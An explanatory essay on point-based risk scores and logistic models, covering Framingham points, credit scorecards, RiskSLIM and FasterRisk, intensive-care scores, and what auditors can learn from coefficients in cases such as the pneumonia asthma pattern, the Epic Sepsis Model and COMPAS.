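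In Sullivan's slides, the equation gives a 52-year-old man who smokes, with total cholesterol of 220, HDL ("good") cholesterol of 45 and an untreated systolic blood pressure of 146, a 17% chance of a heart attack or coronary death within ten years. The sheet gives him 14 points, or 16%, which is close. At 49, with the same measurements, he would get 15 points, or 20%, and his estimated risk would drop to 16% on his fiftieth birthday. The sheet sets the points for age, cholesterol and smoking by age band, so turning fifty adds 3 points for age but removes 2 for cholesterol and 2 for smoking. The equation has no bands, so its estimate cannot jump like this.

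How many people does this affect? The slides compare the two versions in 2,439 people, using the three risk categories that guided treatment:

| Risk by the equation | Under 10% by points | 10–20% by points | Over 20% by points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 1,642 | 10 | 0 |
| 10–20% | 110 | 410 | 5 |
| Over 20% | 0 | 69 | 193 |

(One cell of the slide is garbled, and 5 is the value that reproduces the agreement statistic printed below it.) In all, 194 people, or 8%, changed category, and 179 of them moved down. The problem was worse among the 262 people the equation put above 20%, the level that called for aggressive treatment. The points moved 69 of them, or 26%, to a lower category.

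*Coronary Risk Assessment by Point-Based vs. Equation-Based Framingham Models*, by Gordon, Polansky and colleagues, later compared the two versions as well. UCSF (2010), where some of them worked, announced in its headline that the simplified guideline may miscalculate risk for millions. Michael Steinman, one of the researchers, called the points a substantial improvement on having no standard method, but saw little reason to keep using them when almost any computer or handheld device could run the equation. Steinman also warned that the researchers had not tested whether the people whose treatment would change would be better or worse off.

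### Credit scorecards

Lenders also use points, but on a much finer scale. A credit scorecard starts by cutting each predictor into bins and giving each bin a weight of evidence:

weight of evidence = ln(share of all good loans in the bin / share of all bad loans in the bin)

An invented lender has 9,000 repaid loans and 1,000 defaults. Home owners account for 5,400 of the repaid loans (60%) and 300 of the defaults (30%), so their weight of evidence is ln(0.6/0.3) = 0.69. Renters account for the other 40% of repaid loans and 70% of defaults, so theirs is ln(0.4/0.7) = −0.56. The lender replaces each applicant's recorded facts with the matching weights of evidence and fits a logistic regression to them. With one predictor, the coefficient is 1. With several that share some of the same information, such as home ownership and age, the coefficients are usually smaller.

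The lender then chooses a scale by fixing two things: a score that corresponds to certain odds of repayment, and the number of points that double those odds. Suppose that 600 points mean odds of 30 to 1, and that 20 more points double them:

score = 600 + (20 / ln 2) × ln(odds / 30)

A score of 620 then means odds of 60 to 1. In the one-predictor model, home owners have odds of 18 to 1 and score 585, while renters have odds of about 5 to 1 and score 549.

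Rounding hardly matters on this scale. Half a point changes the odds by less than 2%, and even if ten items were all rounded by half a point in the same direction, the odds would be off by less than a fifth. The points are tedious to add by hand, but a bank can add them by computer.

Bins lose detail because the scorecard treats everyone in a bin alike. But they can also capture patterns that a straight line would miss, such as default being common among the youngest and oldest applicants and rare in between. Lenders can also give missing values their own bin, so an incomplete application still gets a score.

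### Choosing the whole numbers directly

Conventional rounding changes each coefficient separately after the fit. If 1.5 becomes 2, the other weights stay where they were, even though lowering one of them might offset part of the error. Ustun and Rudin (2019), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, proposed searching for the best whole numbers from the start. Their method, RiskSLIM, finds the points that minimize

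average log loss + C₀ × (number of predictors with non-zero points)

where every weight must be a whole number, for example from −5 to 5. The constant C₀ sets how much fit the developer will give up to remove one predictor. Developers can add their own conditions, such as at most three cut-offs for age, or a rule that two related predictors may not both appear.

The best whole-number weights are hard to find. For ordinary logistic regression, the loss is shaped like a smooth bowl, and software can follow the slope to the bottom. Whole-number weights allow only scattered points on the bowl, and the lowest of these may not be the one nearest the bottom. With 36 candidate predictors, there are about 38 billion ways to pick five and give each a non-zero whole-number weight between −5 and 5. The general problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly as the number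 of predictors grows. Justin and colleagues add that the number of variables is often a poor guide to difficulty, which depends more on how closely the problem resembles an easier version that allows fractions.

RiskSLIM avoids checking every combination. It replaces the curved loss with flat planes that touch it from below, so they are quick to calculate and never overstate the loss. It then splits the possible scores into regions and discards any region where even the lowest value is worse than that of a score it has already found. When no better score is possible, the developer has proof that the current one is the best under the chosen conditions. On simulated data with 50,000 cases and 20 predictors, the algorithm reached a score within 10% of the optimum in nine minutes and the optimum itself in just under four hours.

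If a provably optimal score predicts badly, its developer knows that the cause is the limits placed on it, such as the limit of five predictors. With a rounded score, the cause could also be the rounding.

Ustun and Rudin compared RiskSLIM with three common shortcuts on six datasets, allowing at most five predictors and 20 minutes of computing. Plain rounding rounds each coefficient to the nearest whole number. Rescaled rounding scales the coefficients up until the largest is 5, then rounds them. Unit weighting gives every chosen predictor a weight of 1 or −1, as Burgess did for parole in 1928. Each cell shows the AUC on held-out cases, followed by the average gap between predicted and observed risk.

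| Outcome (number of cases) | Plain rounding | Rescaled rounding | Unit weights | RiskSLIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income (32,561) | 0.787; 10.5% | 0.813; 19.5% | 0.814; 25.4% | 0.854; 2.6% |
| Breast cancer (961) | 0.832; 10.5% | 0.846; 16.2% | 0.842; 8.5% | 0.843; 5.0% |
| Poisonous mushroom (8,124) | 0.890; 22.1% | 0.951; 8.0% | 0.969; 19.9% | 0.989; 1.8% |
| Rearrest after prison (22,530) | 0.555; 7.3% | 0.692; 24.2% | 0.698; 21.8% | 0.699; 2.4% |
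| Spam email (4,601) | 0.620; 15.0% | 0.875; 29.5% | 0.861; 33.4% | 0.928; 11.7% |
| Sale by telephone (41,188) | 0.574; 2.6% | 0.700; 11.2% | 0.715; 6.2% | 0.760; 1.3% |

Simply rounding each coefficient to the nearest whole number fails because every coefficient between −0.5 and 0.5 becomes zero. In the readmission model, this would drop age and earlier admissions and give diabetes and low albumin one point each. In the telephone-sales data, it removed every predictor, so every customer got the same predicted risk. That risk was close to the average, so the calibration gap was only 2.6%. Calibration alone is therefore a poor test, because it can look good even when the model cannot distinguish between customers.

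The very poor calibration figures for rescaled rounding and unit weights are worse than a careful developer would get, because one point in these comparisons always stood for one full unit of log-odds, even after the coefficients had grown. The Framingham method converts points back to log-odds, as in the readmission example, where each point counted for 0.30. Ustun and Rudin acknowledge that their shortcuts may not match real practice. They also tried correcting the rounded scores afterwards, which improved calibration but still left some groups with higher predicted risk but lower observed risk than others.

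AUC allows a fairer comparison because it does not depend on the size of a point. RiskSLIM's AUC was higher than the best shortcut's by 0.053 for spam, 0.040 for income and only 0.001 for rearrest, and it was slightly lower for breast cancer. The proof of optimality seems to have contributed little. RiskSLIM completed one within 20 minutes on only two of the six datasets, breast cancer and mushrooms. A method that needs less computation matched RiskSLIM's AUC for income and telephone sales. It fitted 1,100 regressions, rounded them all and then adjusted one weight at a time. Most of the benefit in those two cases came from trying many candidates and comparing them by their loss after rounding.

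### FasterRisk brings back the unit

RiskSLIM fixes the value of a point at one unit of log-odds, which multiplies the odds by 2.72. A decade of age in the readmission model multiplies them by 1.35, so it would have to count for nothing or for far too much. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *FasterRisk*, removed this restriction and made the search much quicker. Their method has three steps:

1. **A sparse fit.** Find an accurate logistic regression with few predictors and decimal coefficients. The algorithm adds one predictor at a time and keeps the ten best partial models at each stage, so an early choice can't rule out everything else.
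2. **A pool of near-optimal fits.** Swap one predictor for another, refit, and keep the new model if its loss is no more than 30% above that of the first. This samples the Rashomon set, the collection of models that are nearly as accurate as the best.
3. **Scaled rounding.** Multiply each model's coefficients by up to 20 different numbers. For each multiplier, round the coefficients one at a time, choosing up or down so that later roundings offset earlier ones. Keep the version with the lowest loss.

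The multiplier is the reciprocal of the Framingham unit, since multiplying by 3.33 is the same as dividing by 0.30. FasterRisk tries several units and uses the data to choose one, whereas Framingham's statisticians fixed one in advance. To get the risk, a developer divides the total, including the intercept, by the multiplier and then applies the logistic formula. The user sees only the whole numbers and the table of risks.

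A pool of scores, unlike a single best score, gives users a choice. For breast lesions, FasterRisk produced two five-item scorecards from the same data, with AUCs of 0.853 and 0.859 on new cases. One gives points for an oval shape, and the other uses a second age cut-off instead. A radiologist who distrusts one of these items can use the other card with little change in AUC.

Liu and colleagues report that their method achieved higher AUCs than RiskSLIM and the pooled rounding methods on their datasets, and ran in minutes. RiskSLIM reached their 15-minute limit for any score with more than one predictor on loan data, and for any with more than two on the COMPAS criminal-justice data. Its AUCs were still lower when it was given an hour.

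### Points in intensive care

Intensive care is a harder test, because hospitals have used points to predict deaths there since the early 1980s. Established scores include OASIS, SAPS II and APACHE IVa. In *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients*, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2023) extended FasterRisk into GroupFasterRisk, which lets users limit the number of measurements and require that risk only rises, or only falls, as a measurement increases. They fitted it to 30,238 patients from a Boston hospital and tested it on patients from other American hospitals.

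| Score | Variables | AUC, Boston | AUC, other hospitals | Actual ÷ predicted deaths, Boston |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroupFasterRisk | 10 | 0.813 | 0.844 | 0.99 |
| OASIS | 10 | 0.775 | 0.805 | 0.69 |
| GroupFasterRisk | 15 | 0.836 | 0.859 | 1.00 |
| SAPS II | 17 | 0.795 | 0.844 | 0.49 |
| GroupFasterRisk | 40 | 0.858 | 0.864 | 1.00 |
| APACHE IVa | 142 | – | 0.873 | – |

The new scores rank patients better than the established ones of similar size, and with 40 variables they come within 0.01 of a score that uses 142. In the last column, SAPS II predicted twice as many deaths as occurred, but the comparison favors the new scores. SAPS II dates from 1993, whereas the new scores were trained on patients from the same hospital as the test patients. A new intercept would correct much of SAPS II's error. The other hospitals provide better evidence, because the 15-variable score remained accurate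 there without adjustment. Actual deaths were 1.00 times the predicted number for women and 1.05 times for men.

Random forests had the highest AUCs in Zhu and colleagues' comparison, although the paper describes its GroupFasterRisk scores as on par with black boxes. The random forests used about a million parameters, compared with at most 82 for GroupFasterRisk. AutoScore, a package that automates the older approach of cutting measurements into categories, fitting a regression and converting it to points, used about 100 parameters and did substantially worse. Fitting a GroupFasterRisk score took at most two hours on a laptop.

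Dividing each measurement into 100 bins gave an average AUC of 0.828 on validation data, while dividing it into five gave 0.840. The extra bins fitted chance patterns in the sample, so coarse categories did not reduce accuracy in this case and may even have improved it. The differences are smaller than the spread between settings, but they are evidence against the assumption that categories always reduce accuracy.

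The 15-variable points card has totals that run past 100, and its risk table implies that adding about six or seven points doubles the odds. This fine scale helps explain why the card loses so little to rounding, but it also makes the total slow to add up by hand at the bedside.

### Boosted points and other work in 2026

In principle, large enough whole numbers can approximate any set of coefficients. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, whole-number scores can match the capacity of ordinary linear models. Its method chooses points to maximize net benefit, which counts true positives and subtracts false positives weighted by their relative harm. *Buffered AUC maximization for scoring systems via mixed-integer optimization* (2026) instead optimizes ranking, using a substitute for the AUC that is easier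 to maximize, and limits the number of questions a user must answer. The AUC does not measure calibration, so a developer would still have to convert such a score into risks and check them.

Other methods choose the cut-offs and the points together, so nobody has to fix the age bands beforehand. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) credits this approach to Molero-Río and D'Ambrosio in 2024. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) uses language-model agents to build scores closer to a checklist, where each item counts one point. Such lists are easy to remember, but they use unit weights, as Burgess did, so the total needs its own table of observed risks.

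*Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (Georgantas and Richiardi, 2026) derives its points from boosting, the method behind XGBoost. Each tree makes a single test, such as whether the patient is 70 or over. Trees that share a test can be merged into one rule by adding their values, which reduces hundreds of boosting rounds to a short table. Because each tree makes only one test, the score can't represent interactions between variables.

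They tested the method on twelve datasets, four each for yes-or-no outcomes, survival times and continuous quantities, and repeated each experiment on 50 random splits. For yes-or-no outcomes, their scores averaged 17.0 rules, about 60% fewer than AutoScore's 41.4. For survival times, they report 16% fewer. Each rule is a cut-off, and a person using a printed table looks up one cell per measurement no matter how many cut-offs the row contains. Having fewer rules makes the table easier to read and check, but it doesn't reduce the number of additions by 60%.

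| Outcome | Logistic regression | AutoScore | Boosted points | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank disease risk | 0.745 | 0.720 | 0.743 | 0.756 |
| Cardiovascular disease | 0.782 | 0.784 | 0.786 | 0.801 |
| Diabetes | 0.825 | 0.801 | 0.817 | 0.820 |
| Home-equity credit | 0.789 | 0.764 | 0.776 | 0.801 |

The boosted points had a higher AUC than AutoScore on all four datasets, though by only 0.002 for cardiovascular disease. XGBoost beat them on every dataset, by 0.003 to 0.025. Ordinary logistic regression beat them on three of the four, but only the difference on the credit dataset clearly exceeds the variation between splits. Georgantas and Richiardi compared these models on AUC alone, so their results do not show how well calibrated the models are.

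Their points are also decimals. In their heart-failure example, an age of 60 to 69 counts for 0.9 and an age of 70 or more for 1.6. Multiplying by ten turns these into the whole numbers 9 and 16, and about seven points then double the risk. The estimated risk still jumps from one band to the next. As they point out, the table, read literally, gives a 70-year-old twice the risk of a 69-year-old. Where risk rises gradually, as it does with age, they suggest drawing a sloping line between the bands. That would remove the jump but bring back the multiplication that the points were meant to avoid.

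## What can an auditor learn from the coefficients, and when do they mislead?

An auditor can learn a good deal from the readmission model's five numbers without seeing any patient data. Race, sex and insurance are not predictors, so they cannot affect the score directly. The four coefficients, for age, earlier admissions, diabetes and low albumin, are all positive, as a doctor would expect, because each of these should make readmission more likely. If one were negative, the auditor would ask the developers why.

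The sizes of the coefficients are harder to compare because they depend on the units. Age has the smallest coefficient, 0.30 per decade, and it would be 0.03 if the developers had measured age in years. Yet being 90 rather than 50 adds 1.2 to the log-odds, while low albumin adds only 0.9. To see which predictors matter most, the auditor has to multiply each coefficient by the range of values that real patients have.

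A linear term can give implausible predictions at extreme values. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a patient with 40 hospital visits on record. If these were all admissions, the readmission model would add 0.45 × 40 = 18 to the log-odds, putting the risk above 99.999% even for an otherwise healthy 50-year-old. The paper's model, which fits a curve to each predictor, added 0.31 for the 40 visits, though it also counted recent visits separately. A developer who noticed the problem could cap the count at five.

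The auditor can also recompute any past score from the patient's records. Checking a random sample this way might have caught the QRISK2 fault years earlier. Anyone who has an ensemble's model file can rerun its old scores too, so this check depends on disclosure rather than on the logistic form.

### The pneumonia models

The best-known argument for reading a model before using it comes from a mid-1990s project on pneumonia. Gregory Cooper and colleagues compared several methods of predicting which patients would die, and published the comparison in 1997. The aim was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others at home, which is cheaper and, for low-risk patients, safer. Neural networks predicted best. According to Caruana and colleagues, the networks had an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, and led by about 0.02 on another.

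A less accurate method in the same project produced if-then rules that people could read. One rule gave pneumonia patients with asthma a lower risk of death than those without it. The pattern was real, because hospitals considered these patients to be at high risk and usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner.

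Suppose, using invented figures, that 15% of asthmatic patients would die if treated at home and 5% die in intensive care, while 11% of other patients die. The records contain only the 5% rate for asthmatic patients. If a hospital used a model fitted to those records to decide whom to admit, it might send asthmatic patients home and so deny them the treatment that made their risk look low.

The logistic regression had learned the same pattern, but its developers could correct it by changing the asthma coefficient from negative to zero or positive. They could have repaired the neural networks too, for example by dropping the asthma variable or retraining without asthmatic patients. But they worried that the networks might contain similar patterns that nobody knew about, for instance if pregnant women had also received especially aggressive care. The developers therefore chose logistic regression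 for use with patients, despite its lower AUC.

Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, 10.9% of whom died. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.843, a random forest 0.846, boosted trees 0.849 and their own additive model 0.858. Like asthma, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the additive model's predicted risk, probably for the same reason. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk abstract published by the AAAS, Caruana said the team was unaware of the chest pain pattern in the 1990s because the rule-based system had produced no rule about it.

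Chest pain and chronic lung disease were in the same data, so a logistic regression would probably have given them negative coefficients as well. The researchers had chosen the model because people could read it, but apparently nobody read those coefficients with enough suspicion, which weakens the case for logistic regression.

Correcting the asthma coefficient is also hard. Setting it to zero would imply that asthma makes no difference, and an analyst can't estimate the right positive value from the data, because few asthmatic patients went without intensive treatment. If the analyst drops asthma and refits the model, related predictors such as wheezing may take on some of its negative weight. Whether the coefficient is wrong at all depends on the model's purpose. Caruana (2022) points out that the uncorrected model suits a health insurer, which wants to know how patients will fare under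 the care they normally get. The same model is dangerous for a doctor deciding what care to give.

### What an auditor can do with an ensemble

An auditor with a working copy of an ensemble could find the asthma pattern in a few minutes by scoring 1,000 past patients twice, first with the asthma field set to "no" and then with it set to "yes", and checking whether the second score was usually lower. The same test would have worked on the neural networks. The pneumonia data had 46 predictors, so 46 such tests would cover them one at a time.

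Combinations of predictors are harder to audit. Among 46 predictors there are 1,035 pairs and 15,180 groups of three, and in an ensemble, asthma may raise the predicted risk for one kind of patient and lower it for another. A logistic score includes only the interactions its analyst added.

Friedman's partial dependence plot, a tool for summarizing boosted trees, extends the two-score test to predictors with many values. The auditor sets age to 50 for every patient, averages the predicted risks, repeats this for 51, 52 and so on, and plots the averages. Averaging can hide opposing effects. If asthma lowers the predicted risk by six percentage points for 500 older patients and raises it by six for 500 younger ones, the plot for asthma is flat. Drawing a separate line for each patient would reveal the split. The method also creates impossible patients, such as a 20-year-old with the medical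 history of an 80-year-old, and the ensemble's predictions for them may mean little.

Developers can rule out some patterns in advance with a monotonic constraint, which prevents the predicted risk from falling as a chosen predictor rises. In boosted trees, the algorithm rejects any split that would break the constraint and keeps later splits within the same limits. Caruana's 2022 slides use a monotonic constraint to remove an apparent drop in pneumonia risk after age 100, where there were very few patients. For asthma, someone would have to think of adding the constraint beforehand. It would stop the model from treating asthma as protective, but the fitted effect would probably be zero, which is still too low.

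Other tests need only the model's outputs. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) silently ran a boosted ensemble that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on 198,494 visits to Mass General Brigham hospitals. By one standard definition of sepsis, its AUC was 0.89 overall, 0.90 for women and 0.88 for men, and 0.92 for Black patients and 0.88 for White patients, but it was 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. The 68% of visits in which the patient went home from the emergency department raised the overall AUC, because few of these patients had sepsis and the model could easily rank them below the sick ones.

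An auditor could not have found this from the coefficients, because it depends on who the patients are. A logistic score needs the same tests by group as a black-box ensemble, and both also need a calibration check within each group.

### Correlated predictors share their weight

Coefficients can mislead an auditor when two inputs carry nearly the same information. Suppose the readmission model contained two counts of earlier admissions, one from the hospital and one from the patient's insurer, which agree for nearly everyone. The predictions then depend almost entirely on the sum of the two coefficients, and the data do little to determine how that sum is split. The table shows three versions of the model for the 70-year-old with two earlier admissions and diabetes. In the last column, the patient has moved to a hospital that receives no insurer data and records the insurer's count as zero.

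| Coefficient, hospital count | Coefficient, insurer count | Risk, both counts 2 | Risk, insurer count recorded as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0 | 13.0% | 13.0% |
| 0.225 | 0.225 | 13.0% | 8.7% |
| 1.45 | −1.00 | 13.0% | 52.5% |

An auditor reading the third version might think that admissions on the insurer's list protect patients, but the same software might reverse the two signs in another sample.

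Many developers use penalized logistic regression, which adds a penalty for large coefficients to the log loss. One common penalty spreads the weight across similar predictors, as in the second row. Another tends to keep one of them and drop the rest, as in the first row, and which one it keeps may be close to random. A predictor's absence from the model is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't matter.

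Caruana and colleagues likewise warn that adding or removing one variable and retraining their additive models would change the curves for related variables. An auditor can find unstable coefficients by refitting the model on many random resamples of the patients and seeing which ones change sign. This requires the original data, which a printed formula does not include.

### Predictors that only correct other predictors

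A predictor can have a large coefficient even if it is unrelated to the outcome. Such a predictor, called a suppressor variable, improves the predictions by removing irrelevant variation from another predictor. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so the same reading can be high for a young person and low for an old one, and a model can use age to adjust for this.

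To put invented numbers on this, let normal pressure be 100 plus half the person's age, and let each unit above normal add 0.05 to the log-odds:

L = −3 + 0.05 × (pressure − 100 − 0.5 × age) = −8 + 0.05 × pressure − 0.025 × age

A 40-year-old with a pressure of 120 and an 80-year-old with 140 both have normal readings for their age, and both have a risk of 4.7%. If both have a reading of 130, the 40-year-old's risk is 7.6% and the 80-year-old's is 2.9%. The disease is equally common at every age, and the model uses age only to work out what pressure is normal. An auditor who saw the age coefficient of −0.025 might still conclude that the disease becomes less common with age.

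*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) reduces the problem to two columns of data. The first contains the signal plus noise, and the second contains only that same noise. The best model subtracts the second column from the first, with weights of 1 and −1, so the pure noise gets as much weight in magnitude as the column that contains the signal.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) describes a remedy that Haufe and colleagues proposed in 2014. The analyst calculates the covariance between each predictor and the model's output, which measures how much the two rise and fall together. In the blood pressure example, the covariance is correctly positive for pressure and zero for age. An auditor who has only the formula can't calculate it, because that requires data on the patients, or at least on how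 the predictors vary together.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) concludes that such examples refute the view, which it attributes to Rudin among others, that linear models are easy to interpret. That conclusion is too strong, because the formula still shows exactly how the score changes when age changes and pressure stays the same, even though it does not show how age is related to the disease. Rudin's case for interpretable models rests mainly on being able to follow and check the calculation, which is still possible when a model includes suppressors.

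Suppressors are not a reason to prefer an ensemble, because tools used to explain ensembles also assign importance to them. Haufe and colleagues list SHAP values, partial dependence plots and Breiman's method of scrambling a predictor among the tools that do this. They accept that a model with few predictors leaves fewer possible suppressors to investigate.

### Coefficients are not causal effects

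A table of coefficients can mislead an auditor who reads it as a list of things to change, as the invented patients below show. In both groups, 30% of patients with kidney disease return to hospital, compared with 10% of those without it.

| | Patients | With kidney disease | Readmitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 1,000 | 400 | 180 (18%) |
| No diabetes | 1,000 | 100 | 120 (12%) |

A logistic regression with both predictors gives kidney disease a coefficient of 1.35 and diabetes a coefficient of zero. The zero is right for prediction, because diabetes adds no information once the model includes kidney disease. But if diabetes caused the extra kidney disease, preventing diabetes would cut diabetic patients' readmission rate from 18% to 12%. The diabetes coefficient excludes this entire effect because the effect runs through kidney disease.

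Epidemiologists Daniel Westreich and Sander Greenland named this mistake the "Table 2 fallacy" in 2013, because medical papers often list their adjusted coefficients in Table 2. Listing them together suggests that they all measure the same kind of effect. In this example, the coefficient for kidney disease may be close to its full effect, while the one for diabetes leaves out any effect that passes through kidney disease.

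A predictor can also indicate high risk without causing it. Caruana and colleagues describe a patient whose six largest contributions to readmission risk all came from drugs, most of them cancer treatments. Together they added about 1.5 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 4.7 (the paper says the odds triple). One of the six was ondansetron, which treats nausea caused by chemotherapy. Withholding it would lower the patient's score but would not change the cancer.

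### Proxies and formulas too long to read

A model can disadvantage a group even when group membership isn't a predictor. Suppose a lender leaves out ethnicity but adds 0.7 to the log-odds of default for applicants from certain postal districts. If 80% of one ethnic group and 20% of another live in those districts, this term raises the first group's average log-odds by 0.7 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.42 relative to the second's, which corresponds to multiplying the odds by about 1.5. An auditor who has the coefficients and each group's average for every predictor can repeat this calculation for each term and split the whole gap in average log-odds exactly among the terms. The coefficients alone would show only that some districts count against an applicant.

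Some proxies are easier to suspect from their wording. In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) point to a question on the COMPAS form about how hard it is to find a job above minimum wage "compared to others". They regard it as a direct proxy for socioeconomic status.

An auditor can also mistake a correction for bias. Haufe and colleagues note that a weight on a protected trait may be there to remove that trait's influence from another predictor. Suppose a hiring test gives one group ten points less than another group of equal ability. A model needs group membership to add the ten points back, so deleting that term would restore the test's bias. This doesn't settle whether the law would permit such a term.

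All these checks require a formula short enough to read. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that linear models are not always more interpretable than neural networks. To match a network's accuracy, analysts often have to give a linear model heavily processed predictors, and a coefficient is no clearer than the variable it multiplies. "Earlier admissions" is easy to understand, but even a doctor who knows that creatinine measures kidney function would have trouble interpreting the logarithm of a patient's highest creatinine reading in two days divided by the past year's median.

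A model can also have too many terms to audit easily. The hospital readmission model that Caruana and colleagues built used 3,956 facts about each patient and had more than 4,400 terms. An auditor who spent a minute on each term would need over 70 hours. Many of the predictors overlap. For example, the model counts inpatient visits over the past three, six and twelve months and over the patient's lifetime, so one new admission raises all four counts. If a logistic version gave these counts coefficients of 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, the admission would add 0.50 to the log-odds, and no single coefficient would show that total.

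The team still calls this model intelligible, partly because fewer than 100 terms usually matter for any one patient. That may help a doctor treating a particular patient, but it helps an auditor less, because a dangerous term may affect only patients whose cases nobody has reviewed.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

An auditor loses most of the benefit of logistic regression when the model is kept secret. Epic Systems, whose patient record software many American hospitals use, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The first version was a penalized logistic regression. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, and Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83.

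Researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospitalizations and found an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). The model raised alerts in 18% of hospitalizations but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. A patient who triggered an alert had a 12% chance of having sepsis during the rest of the stay, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled this study with two others and reported an AUC of 0.65, with results at individual sites ranging from 0.54 to 0.72.

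Publishing the formula would have exposed part of the problem. The model used antibiotics as a predictor, which Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, name as a possible reason for its poor results. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alert that depends on the order may come too late to help. Anyone with a list of the predictors could have raised this objection.

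Another flaw, which an auditor could not discover by studying the coefficients, was the outcome Epic trained the model to predict. According to the Michigan researchers, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model therefore learned to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians would recognize and when they would recognize them.

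Epic replaced the model in 2022 with gradient-boosted trees that hospitals can tune to their own patients. Wong and colleagues compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. The new version had a higher AUC at every site, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. The improvement can't be attributed to the trees alone, because Epic had also addressed earlier criticisms of the design and all four systems had tuned the new version locally.

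The new version still raises many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts. As of August 2025, more than 100 health care organizations were still using the logistic version.

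Epic's black-box ensemble thus outperformed its proprietary logistic regression. Hospitals found that the old model was weak and the new one was better by comparing scores with outcomes, which didn't require seeing how either model worked. But hundreds of hospitals were already using the first version when it was tested this way.

### COMPAS

COMPAS also seems to have a simple form. A guide for its users prints a formula for the risk of violent reoffending, with the letter w in place of every weight:

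score = −w × age − w × age at first arrest + w × history of violence + w × vocation and education + w × history of noncompliance

Rudin, Wang and Coker tested this formula on records from Broward County, Florida. For people who had been arrested only once and had no other known risk factors, only age should affect the score, so the lowest score at each age should fall on a straight line. The lowest scores followed a bent line instead. For general reoffending, they fell by about 0.056 per year up to age 33, 0.032 per year from 33 to 50, and 0.021 per year after that.

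COMPAS's owner, Northpointe (now equivant), replied that the formula was an informal description and that the guide did not cover transformations of the variables. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), Rudin, Wang and Coker answered that the formula was an equation, and that practitioners or reporters might well take it literally. They also noted Northpointe's statement that COMPAS was a logistic regression on a small set of transformed features, which would mean the company had gone to court to protect an ordinary kind of model.

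The bend matters because ProPublica's analysis had assumed a straight line for age. When Rudin, Wang and Coker removed their estimate of the age effect, adding race to boosted trees reduced the typical error in predicting the remaining score only from 0.520 to 0.506. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are known. Their evidence is incomplete because they lacked answers to the questions on work, education and drug use. ProPublica, unlike Northpointe, had published its data and code, so outsiders could rerun its analysis. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an important error in the data.

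Secrecy more directly harms the people being scored. New York's parole board refused Glenn Rodríguez parole in 2016 after he received a high COMPAS score, despite his nearly perfect record of rehabilitation. According to *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017), an opinion article in The New York Times, Rodríguez found that one of the inputs was wrong. He could not show how much the error had changed his score because the weights were secret. If they had been public, he could have multiplied that input's weight by the size of the error and shown the board a corrected score. Instead, he went before the board again with the same score, and it released him in 2017. The board still used a version of COMPAS in 2023, when Fordham Law's Martha Rayner criticized its secrecy in the *Times Union*.

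Rudin, Wang and Coker also found several people with long or serious criminal records and the lowest possible score. They suspected wrong or missing inputs but could not confirm it. They warn that a 1% error rate on a form with over 100 questions could put several mistakes on almost every form, which is an overstatement. With 137 questions and independent errors, about 75% of forms would have at least one mistake and 40% would have two or more. In *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant says that the risk score uses only six inputs and that most of the 137 questions assess people's needs. By Rudin, Wang and Coker's later count, the violence score uses up to 26 questions, so at the same error rate 23% of violence scores would contain an error.

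Typing errors can affect short, open scores too. Rudin, Wang and Coker cite a defendant in California whose criminal history someone mistyped into a very simple scoring system. The court released him before trial, and he murdered a bystander. But a short form has fewer entries to mistype, and a lawyer can check every one.

A court would apparently lose little accuracy by using a short rule, since Rudin, Wang and Coker say that neither COMPAS nor the most powerful machine-learning methods predict reoffending better than very simple rules. Their 2020 paper gives one such rule, found by an algorithm called CORELS. It predicts a new arrest for men aged 19 or 20, for anyone aged 21 or 22 with two or three earlier offenses, and for anyone with more than three earlier offenses. They do not recommend using the rule, but they value it because a reader can see what it does and criticize it.

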